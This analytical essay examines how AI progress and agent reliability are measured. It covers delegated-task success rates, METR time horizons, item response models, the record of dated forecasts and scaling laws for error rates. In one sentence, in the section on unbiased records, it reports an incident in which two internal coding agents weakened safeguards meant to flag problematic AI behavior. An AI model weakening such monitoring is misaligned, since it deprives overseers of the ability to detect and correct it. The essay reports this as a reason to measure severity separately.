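Naam criticized Anthropic for releasing less data than OpenAI. Two weeks later, Anthropic published the curve of its models' pretraining loss, which measures their error at predicting text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. The curve therefore can't replace the data Naam said was missing.

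The strongest objection to the claim that the gap is widening is that some real tasks are impossible. A request can contain a mistake, depend on data that doesn't exist or involve an experiment that can't work. A company's records include such tasks, which benchmark makers try to remove. If a fifth of the tasks in both length groups were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would have grown from 19 minutes to 44 minutes, doubling every six months instead of every 19 months, and most of the apparent stall at 80% would disappear.

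Nobody has published what share of agents' tasks at OpenAI are impossible. If the classifier was right, the share can't be above 21% for monitoring, because agents succeeded on 79% of those tasks, but it could be higher for other kinds of work. An impossible task doesn't always excuse the agent, because a useful agent should notice a faulty request and say so quickly.

A share of one fifth would make OpenAI's 80% horizon 2.7 times as long and cut the ratio from 33 to about 12. The lowest ratio that METR's measurements suggest, 14, would fall to about 5. METR's estimates of human time are for newcomers to the code. If OpenAI's are for its own researchers, that difference may explain some of the remaining gap.

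So Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do dependably in these companies. His evidence that the gap keeps growing is much weaker, because it comes from a few months of data at a success rate where a small share of impossible tasks can hide most of the improvement.

### Experts' ratings of ordinary work

Selection is less of a problem if researchers choose the tasks themselves and give them to both older and newer models. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this for a wide range of jobs. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what workers do, and used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They wrote two concrete examples of each task, and five models from a pool of more than 40 attempted each example.

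People with experience in the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A rating of 7 or more meant that the answer was at least minimally sufficient without edits. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. Most tasks took between 20 minutes and 10 hours. The first version of the study, in March 2026, had more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks. A later version has about 61,000 ratings of more than 11,000 tasks.

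Success rates fell slowly as tasks got longer, from 67% on tasks of about 6 minutes to 44% on tasks of about five days. A tenfold increase in task length reduced the log-odds of success by 1.08 in METR's original data, but by only 0.27 in the later version of the labor-market study.

Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed its slope. Errors in the estimated task lengths could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. The type of job doesn't explain it, since the slope for computing and mathematical work was also shallow. They think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, are relatively deterministic, while ordinary work is more varied.

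Newer models did better by a similar amount at every task length. Mertens and colleagues compare this to a rising tide, rather than a wave that suddenly reaches one group of tasks after another. In the first version of the study, they estimated that success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

The speed of this improvement depends heavily on the measure used. In the first version, the length of task that the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months. In the later version, it doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. But the failure rate in the later version took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve, about twice as long as it took on OpenAI's delegated tasks.

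Both figures come from the same ratings. When success hardly depends on task length, a small rise in the success rate lengthens the horizon greatly. With a slope of 0.27, a model's 50% horizon is more than 100,000 times its 80% horizon, so neither number means much. Under a stricter standard that counts only answers of superior quality, the horizon's doubling time shortens to 1.6 months, even though the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

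The study supports part of Naam's case. In the period it covers, even the best models never reached an 80% horizon above about five minutes, because they failed at a substantial share of short tasks. In work like this, a short 80% horizon means that many failures have little to do with task length, not that models break down after five minutes. Preventing those failures would improve reliability more than enabling models to handle longer tasks.

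The study provides less evidence about whether improvement is steady. A constant rise in log-odds fitted the data reasonably well, but the data covered only 15 months, and the newest models were more than a year old by December 2026. Disagreement among raters could also create a floor on the measured failure rate, if some raters would reject answers that most managers would accept.

The study gave the models everything they needed in the prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. This design avoids most selection over time but leaves out much of what makes real work hard. Agents that have to find information, edit files or deal with several people can fail in ways the study could not record.

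### What an unbiased record would contain

To find out whether its agents are becoming more reliable, a company would have to log every task when someone delegates it. Otherwise, tasks that people abandon or forget would drop out of the data. The company should keep unclear outcomes as a separate category and calculate the success rate with and without them. People should check a random sample of the classifier's verdicts, including the successes, and mark requests that nobody could have fulfilled.

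The company would also have to keep the mix of work fixed. It can do this by measuring the success rate s_k for each type of task and combining them with weights w_k that never change:

S(t) = Σ w_k × s_k(t)

If monitoring and coding were weighted equally, the agent in the earlier example that never improved would stay at 52%, whatever mix of tasks people gave it. The agent that improved at both would rise from 52% to 64.5% instead of appearing to get worse.

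Fixed weights don't help if the tasks within a type become harder. To detect this, the company could keep a private archive of old tasks, with the files as they were at the time, and run each new model on them. It could also ask researchers to delegate a small random share of the tasks they would normally do themselves. The results would show how agents do on work that people don't yet trust them with.

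Records of an agent's work should include the reason for every human intervention, to distinguish correcting the agent's mistakes from changing one's mind about the task or approving a step because company rules require it. They should also include the time people spend on checking and repair, since an agent that needs two minutes of help is far more useful than one that needs two hours.

A large AI company probably has enough tasks to detect a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 15%. This takes about 900 independent tasks of each type in each period, or more if some come from the same project.

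Severity should be measured separately, because a simple failure rate counts a wasted hour and serious damage equally. An agent may also complete its task but do harm along the way. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Such failures should be far rarer than ordinary ones. By the rule of three, showing that their rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without such a failure, and someone would have to check every task closely enough to notice one.

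## Fitting trends and checking forecasts against results

A forecast of error rates or time horizons depends on which curve the forecaster fits to past results. Several curves usually fit about equally well, and they can give dates years apart for the same milestone. Telling steady improvement from a plateau therefore requires results at points where the curves predict different values. It also helps to know which forecasting methods have been fairly accurate in the past.

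### Why an S-curve starts out looking exponential

An S-curve with a ceiling L follows

y(t) = L / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/D))

where m is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling. Long before that date, the power of two is so large that adding 1 to it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

y(t) ≈ L × 2^((t − m)/D)

which is exponential growth with a doubling time of D. The S-curve is always lower than this exponential by the fraction y/L, the share of the ceiling it has reached. Its doubling time at any moment is D/(1 − y/L).

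Suppose time horizons follow an S-curve with an initial doubling time of four months. When they reach 10% of their ceiling, they would be 10% shorter than if growth had stayed exponential, and their doubling time would be 4.4 months. Nobody would notice the difference, because METR's confidence interval for a single leading model spans a factor of four or more. About 13 months later, horizons would reach half the ceiling and the doubling time would be eight months.

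Early results also give little information about the ceiling. An S-curve now at 1% of its ceiling and another at 10% can both differ by less than a tenth from the same exponential, even though the first curve's ceiling is ten times as high.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

It is hard to fit a trend to raw scores because models take different tests and the tests differ in difficulty. Item response models, which exam boards have long used to compare students, estimate the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every task at the same time. In a common version, the chance that model i succeeds on task j is

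P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j × (θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the task's difficulty, and the slope a_j is how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model whose ability is 2.2 above the difficulty succeeds 90% of the time if the slope is 1 and 98.8% of the time if the slope is 2.

Such a model can compare AI systems that never took the same test. Suppose A scores 80% on an easy benchmark, B scores 30% on a hard one, and C scores 50% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, A's ability is 1.4 above C's and B's is 2.1 above C's, so B is the stronger system despite its lower score.

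The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works this way, treating each benchmark as a single task. Its zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could equally have chosen 0 and 1. Nguyen and Fithian note that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to anything outside the tests, but that this also makes its numbers harder to interpret.

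METR's time-horizon curve is a similar model that uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans in place of difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated difficulty separately from human time, the models' rescaled abilities almost coincided with METR's horizons, and matched them better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore mainly show the models' ability on its tasks, expressed in hours.

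### Why "acceleration" depends on the axis

An item response model can rank AI systems, but the size of the gaps between them depends largely on the assumption that each task's success rate rises with ability along a logistic curve. If someone stretched the top of the ability scale so that the gap between the two best systems doubled, and bent every task's curve to match, the predicted success rates would stay the same, so no test result could show which scale was right. Only the logistic assumption rules out the stretched scale, and real benchmarks follow logistic curves only roughly.

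If all tasks also have the same slope, a step has a definite meaning because it changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. But this describes performance on test questions, and models' usefulness may rise faster or slower. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee.

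Whether progress seems to speed up can depend on the choice of axis. METR estimated the 50% horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. Measured in hours, that step was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but on a logarithmic axis it was a little more than one doubling, following many earlier doublings.

A complete halt shows up on any scale that preserves the ranking of models, because new models that are no better than old ones get the same value. Error rates on a fixed set of tasks also need no conversion, because a company that delegates those tasks cares about the failures themselves. A claim that progress has stopped, or that errors on certain tasks have halved, is therefore easier to test than a claim that capability is growing faster or slower.

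### Four curves through the same data

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, published in early 2026, Jonas Moss applied an item response model to METR's data. The model bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes people, and adds a random amount because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Moss also estimated the AI models' abilities and the trend in those abilities at the same time, whereas METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a line through the results.

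Moss tried four shapes for the trend in ability. A linear trend means horizons grow exponentially, and a quadratic trend means they grow faster than exponentially. A power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve approaches a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, and by about three when Moss added METR's older data.

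Their forecasts differ much more. The next table shows when each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with AI that could take over programming. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
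| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The interval in each cell assumes the shape of the curve is right, so it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. Moss also treated the human times as exact, because METR had not published the individual timings, and this makes the intervals narrower still than they should be.

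The data do rule out some possibilities. With a linear trend, horizons doubled every 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate. The power law could have described growth that was slowing all along, but the fit gave no support for this. The saturating curve still fits because it can stay nearly straight up to the present and bend later. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the date assumed at the outset.

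METR's data are evidence against a plateau that began by early 2026, but not against a later one, so anyone who uses them to choose between the four futures is relying mostly on prior beliefs.

### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A "typical" 80% horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for that length. A "marginal" 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of all tasks of that length, including the unusually hard ones.

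Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and its odds of success halve when tasks get twice as long. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. Now suppose that at each length, a third of tasks are as hard as tasks ten times as long, and another third are as easy as tasks a tenth as long. On 15-minute tasks, the model would succeed on 98% of the easy third, 80% of the middle third and 29% of the hard third, or 69% overall. Its 80% horizon would therefore be only 6 minutes. Its 50% horizon would still be 60 minutes, because the easy and hard tasks offset each other at that length.

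In Moss's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes, and Moss assumed that this was the typical horizon. People who delegate work need the marginal horizon, because they get whatever tasks come up.

METR's Thomas Kwa disagreed. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the spread in task difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens its 80% horizon. Kwa noted that for the newest model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, far below Moss's typical horizon of about 110 minutes. Moss's marginal horizon was about 5 minutes.

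Moss conceded that METR had not calculated the typical horizon, but doubted that its method gave the marginal horizon either. Alex Barry, the METR statistician behind the sensitivity study, agreed that the marginal definition was right. Barry's separate Bayesian model, which used that definition, gave 80% horizons for recent leading models that were about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long.

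Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks that no human had completed under timed conditions, for which METR relies on estimates. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which widens the spread and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry's model separates timed tasks from estimated ones and uses only the timed ones for the horizon. Barry's explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole gap.

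Reasonable methods thus gave 80% horizons from 5 minutes to well over an hour for the same model, using largely the same data. The gap matters less for forecast dates. Moss estimated that using the marginal definition delays forecast milestones by no more than about a year. This roughly holds for the accelerating curves, but Moss's own figures show a delay of 20 months with the linear trend.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

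In April 2026, Epoch AI compared trends by how well they predicted results that weren't used to fit them. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks with an item response model, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a single straight line, a line with one possible break, and separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and other models. The other five were a line whose slope rises slowly, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

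Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error in predicting later models. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. This method imitates real forecasting and penalizes flexible curves that follow past noise too closely. Epoch AI chose the average error over the next six months as its main criterion before it looked at the results.

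Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, relative to a single straight line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on those three. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

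WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a break in the trend.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared each data series in four ways, including one that fills in daily values between record-setting models. The main conclusions held in all four. Epoch AI also tested whether dropping a single model would change which curve did best, but it describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

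It acknowledges that the three measures showing acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so progress in other areas may not have sped up. Few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models to be included.

The study would also have had difficulty detecting a plateau. Epoch AI constrained five of the eight curves so that they could only bend upward, a sixth was a straight line, and none was an S-curve. Only the two that allow separate slopes could have shown a slowdown. The study shows that progress in 2024 and 2025 was faster than the earlier trend, but not whether it will level off.

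The acceleration could also be partly an artifact of the tests. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 measure multi-step reasoning in mathematics and code, the skills that reasoning models gained. METR's suite moves from very short actions to longer, multi-step tasks at about the same level of ability. If the newer tests separate strong models more sharply, both series would bend upward at about the same time even if ability grew at a constant rate. The two series therefore provide less independent evidence of acceleration than they appear to.

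A later claim of acceleration relies on the same kind of index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

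On the ECI, the speed-up is about 1.9 times if unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump in spring 2026 and the pace otherwise didn't change. Companies have models internally before releasing them, so including unreleased models moves points to earlier dates. If the earlier period contained only released models, this would make recent progress look faster than it was.

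### How much evidence a new measurement provides

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 7 turns even odds into odds of 7 to 1. Even a striking observation hardly helps to choose between the hypotheses if its ratio is near 1.

Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months, and someone suspects that the doubling time has just lengthened to eight months. After t months, the two forecasts are t/4 and t/8 doublings above the starting point, so they differ by t/8 doublings. They differ by one doubling after eight months.

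METR (2026) puts the uncertainty from the choice of tasks alone at often a factor of two in either direction. If that is a 95% range, the standard error s is about half a doubling. With normally distributed errors and a measured growth of x doublings, the likelihood ratio in favor of the faster forecast is

LR = exp([(x − t/8)² − (x − t/4)²] / (2s²))

In the next table, the starting horizon is 24 hours and the new measurement exactly equals the faster forecast. The last column allows for an equally large, independent error in the starting horizon.

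| Months | Horizon, doubling every 4 months | Horizon, doubling every 8 months | Likelihood ratio, start known | Likelihood ratio, start uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 hours | 34 hours | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 96 hours | 48 hours | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 192 hours | 68 hours | 75 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 384 hours | 96 hours | 2,200 | 47 |

Results will rarely match a forecast exactly. Even with a known starting point, there is a 16% chance that the measurement after eight months will be closer to the wrong forecast. A complete halt would show up sooner than a slowdown, because the forecasts would then differ by one doubling after four months.

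Testing more models helps less than one would expect, because their errors are partly shared. All the models attempt the same tasks, and METR compares them with the same human times. If a fraction r of the error variance is common to all n models, the variance of their average is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose a tester measures four models after eight months, each starting from a known horizon, and their average growth matches the faster forecast. If the models' errors are independent, the likelihood ratio favoring that forecast would be about 2,200. If half the error variance is shared, the ratio is about 22, and testing more models could never raise it above 47. If the errors are entirely shared, four models give no more evidence than one.

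Errors shared between dates distort the trend less, because they largely cancel out of the growth rate, as in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. They no longer cancel when the tester switches to new tasks, as METR did twice in 2026, unless the tester also runs the old models on the new tasks.

The largest ratios in the table are also correct only if nothing went wrong with the test. If there is a 1% chance that undetected cheating or a broken harness would produce the same result under the slower forecast, the ratio can't be much higher than 100.

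### The record of dated forecasts

Several groups have made forecasts specific enough to compare with results. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and another measured how accurately image classifiers label images deliberately altered to cause errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled general forecasters when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

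*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, assumed that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. When tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5 in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, commenters compared them with that scenario. In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's longest 50% time horizon for the end of the year, then revised the forecast in March.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
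|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, MATH | 13% in June 2022, 52% in 2025 | 50% in June 2022 | About three years too slow |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, resistance to attacks | 70% in June 2022 | 66% | Slightly too fast |
| AI experts, Olympiad gold | 2030 | July 2025 | Five years too slow |
| General forecasters, Olympiad gold | 2035 | July 2025 | Ten years too slow |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | 85% by the end of August 2025 | 75% then, 94% by April 2026 | About seven months too fast |
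| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 42 minutes | Nearly six times too long |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November | Close |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November | Probably much too long |

Panels that forecast results in mathematics expected progress to take years longer than it did, probably in part because scores on MATH were still near the bottom of their S-curve. The best score was about 7% when Steinhardt's forecasters made their predictions, and six more points in a year may have seemed reasonable. In log-odds, they predicted a rise of 0.7, and the actual rise was 2.6. In May 2026, when the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was still far below 90%, Manifold traders made the same sort of mistake by giving a 4% chance to a score of 90%.

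Extending a straight line on the logarithmic chart of time horizons worked better, but the result depended on which past data the forecaster used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. By November 2026, the best horizon would have reached 8 hours if it had doubled every seven months, the pace since 2019, or 37 hours if it had doubled every four months, the pace of the most recent models. Kinniment and colleagues found a horizon of up to 27 hours, which implies a doubling time of 4.4 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

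Cotra's January forecast combined the two approaches. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised that to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The forecast's 80th percentile was 40 hours. If the best horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December.

Cotra gave up this forecast after seven weeks, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. She wrote that it was no longer plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. From 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lead to about 75 hours by November, so either the February estimate was probably too high or METR's new tasks are harder. Either way, the revision gave one noisy measurement too much weight. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks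 long enough to measure such horizons, so it may never be possible to score the revised forecast exactly.

A forecaster can be too optimistic about one measure of AI progress and too cautious about another in the same year. *AI 2027* was too fast on both measures in the table, and it is still ahead of actual results, since Naam puts its 80% horizon at 111 times what agents achieve inside OpenAI. But on how much AI speeds up AI research, Mowshowitz considers METR's assessment of Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

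Claims that AI had hit a wall were too pessimistic. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model showed a smaller improvement over its predecessor than earlier models had. The report may well have been right about models made larger in the usual way, but many readers took it to mean that progress in general was ending. Since early 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam has risen from 8% to 74.2%, and the longest time horizon has grown from about one hour to 27 hours.

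Claims that progress had hit a wall returned in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to tdo's post, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 less than four months earlier. That is an increase of 0.6 doublings, whereas a four-month doubling time predicts 0.9 and a complete halt predicts none. With the standard error from the earlier example, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 in favor of continued growth, which makes GPT-5 very weak evidence against a wall.

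In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt used a longer series and reached a more careful conclusion. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had considered an 8-hour horizon possible by that August, so GPT-5 led him to expect less explosive progress, but not a plateau. A commenter on tdo's post made a similarly limited claim, correctly predicting that no model would reach eight times GPT-5's 80% horizon that year.

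At least one forecast of a slowdown cannot be judged yet. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold per year and would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. Tenfold growth per year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. The slowdown had not arrived by then, but the forecast also covers 2027.

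Almost all of these forecasts concern what the best models can do at least some of the time. The exception is a test of image classifiers' resistance to attacks, which comes closest to measuring reliability. It was the only one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks on which models did worse than predicted. The forecasters overestimated the score by just four points, and a miss that small on a single test is too little to generalize from. Still, anyone who raises reliability forecasts because capability forecasts have been too low is relying on a record that hardly covers reliability.

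## What more compute and data do to error rates

The curves in the previous section project past results forward in time. But models improve because developers use more compute and data and find better methods. If error rates depend on these inputs in a known way, a forecaster can predict error rates by estimating how much the inputs will grow, instead of looking for the curve that best fits past results.

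### The scaling law for text prediction

The best-known law of this kind comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss, which is its average error at predicting the next token. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p). They fitted the formula

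L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on limited data. Both shrink toward zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It corresponds to the entropy of text, which is how unpredictable text is to an ideal reader. The constants A, B, E, a and b come from the fit.

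Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of data, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the budget to spend most of the increase on size, using 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced the disagreement partly to training settings that had put Kaplan's smaller models at a disadvantage.

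The 2022 constants were wrong, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from one of the original figures and found that the published formula did not fit them. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had biased the data term by about 13%. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refitted formula supports the advice of 20 tokens per parameter, while the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that discrepancies of up to 15% in the reported model sizes hardly affect the main results.

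Halving the size term takes 2^(1/a) times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/b) times as many tokens. Halving both multiplies compute by the product of these two factors.

| Constants | a | b | Parameters to halve the size term | Tokens to halve the data term | Compute to halve both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 7.7 times | 11.4 times | 88 times |
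| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | 49 times |

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.974. Using 49 times as much compute would halve the last two terms but lower the total by only 4%, because the first term, E, makes up 92% of it. Someone who looked only at the total loss would conclude that language models had almost stopped improving in 2022.

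### Why the floor on loss is not a floor on task errors

A loss of 1.817 means that even an ideal model would give the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 16%. Hundreds of words could follow "My sister works as a", and no amount of training can reveal which one the author chose, so the remaining 84% is not an error rate.

A model can complete most tasks without predicting the exact text an author wrote. A programmer can correctly fix a bug in many ways, all of which pass the tests. A model that divides its probability among a thousand correct fixes will have a high loss on the text of any one of them but an error rate of zero.

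Reaching E would not guarantee a low error rate either, because an ideal predictor of human text would reproduce human mistakes. If 2% of the worked solutions in its training data contained a slip, about 2% of the solutions it wrote would too. E does not set a minimum error rate, since developers can get below that level by taking the model's most common answer over several attempts or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely ones.

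### Sudden scores from smooth loss

Suppose an answer consists of n tokens, all of which have to be right, and the model's loss on each of them is ℓ. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

e^(−n × ℓ)

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this formula to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. In the next table, the loss halves with each row.

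| Loss per token | One-token answer right | Ten-token answer right | Wrong tokens out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 2% | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 0.2 |

On the ten-token task, the model seems to learn nothing for two rows and then improves quickly, even though the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same contrast when they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic both ways. When they used enough test questions, they also found that models that had seemed unable to do the sums occasionally got them right. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

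Once failures are rare, the formula gives an error rate close to n × ℓ, so the error rate halves each time ℓ, the loss on the answer, halves. If ℓ keeps falling as a power of compute, and compute grows exponentially, the error rate improves steadily. If ℓ has a floor, the error rate has a floor n times as high.

Some jumps have causes other than the scoring rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test began to rise only when the training loss dropped below a threshold, even when the scoring used the probability of the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so a forecast for a single skill can fail because of one run's starting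 point.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions across five families of models. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other options only, the share dropped to about 40%. Larger models give more probability to the right option, but they may also give more to a wrong one. If the right option rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong one rises from 5% to 25%, the model's answer changes from right to wrong. Averaging over many questions hides these reversals, even though the model has become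 less reliable on the questions affected.

### How well scores can now be predicted

Apple researchers have shown that a simple formula often works on averages. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models in 130 experiments and fitted

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the success rate, C is training compute, and A and α differ between benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests, they first subtracted the score from random guessing. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was 2 points, ranging from half a point on a science test to 5.6 points on the grade-school mathematics of GSM8K.

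When Q is close to 1, −ln(Q) is nearly equal to the error rate, so this law predicts steady improvement for as long as compute grows exponentially. That prediction depends on the assumption that the error rate has no floor above zero. Krajewski and colleagues assumed this because a perfect model could in theory score 100%, and they offer a variant with a ceiling for benchmarks that contain faulty questions. A good fit to models with high error rates can't show that the floor is zero.

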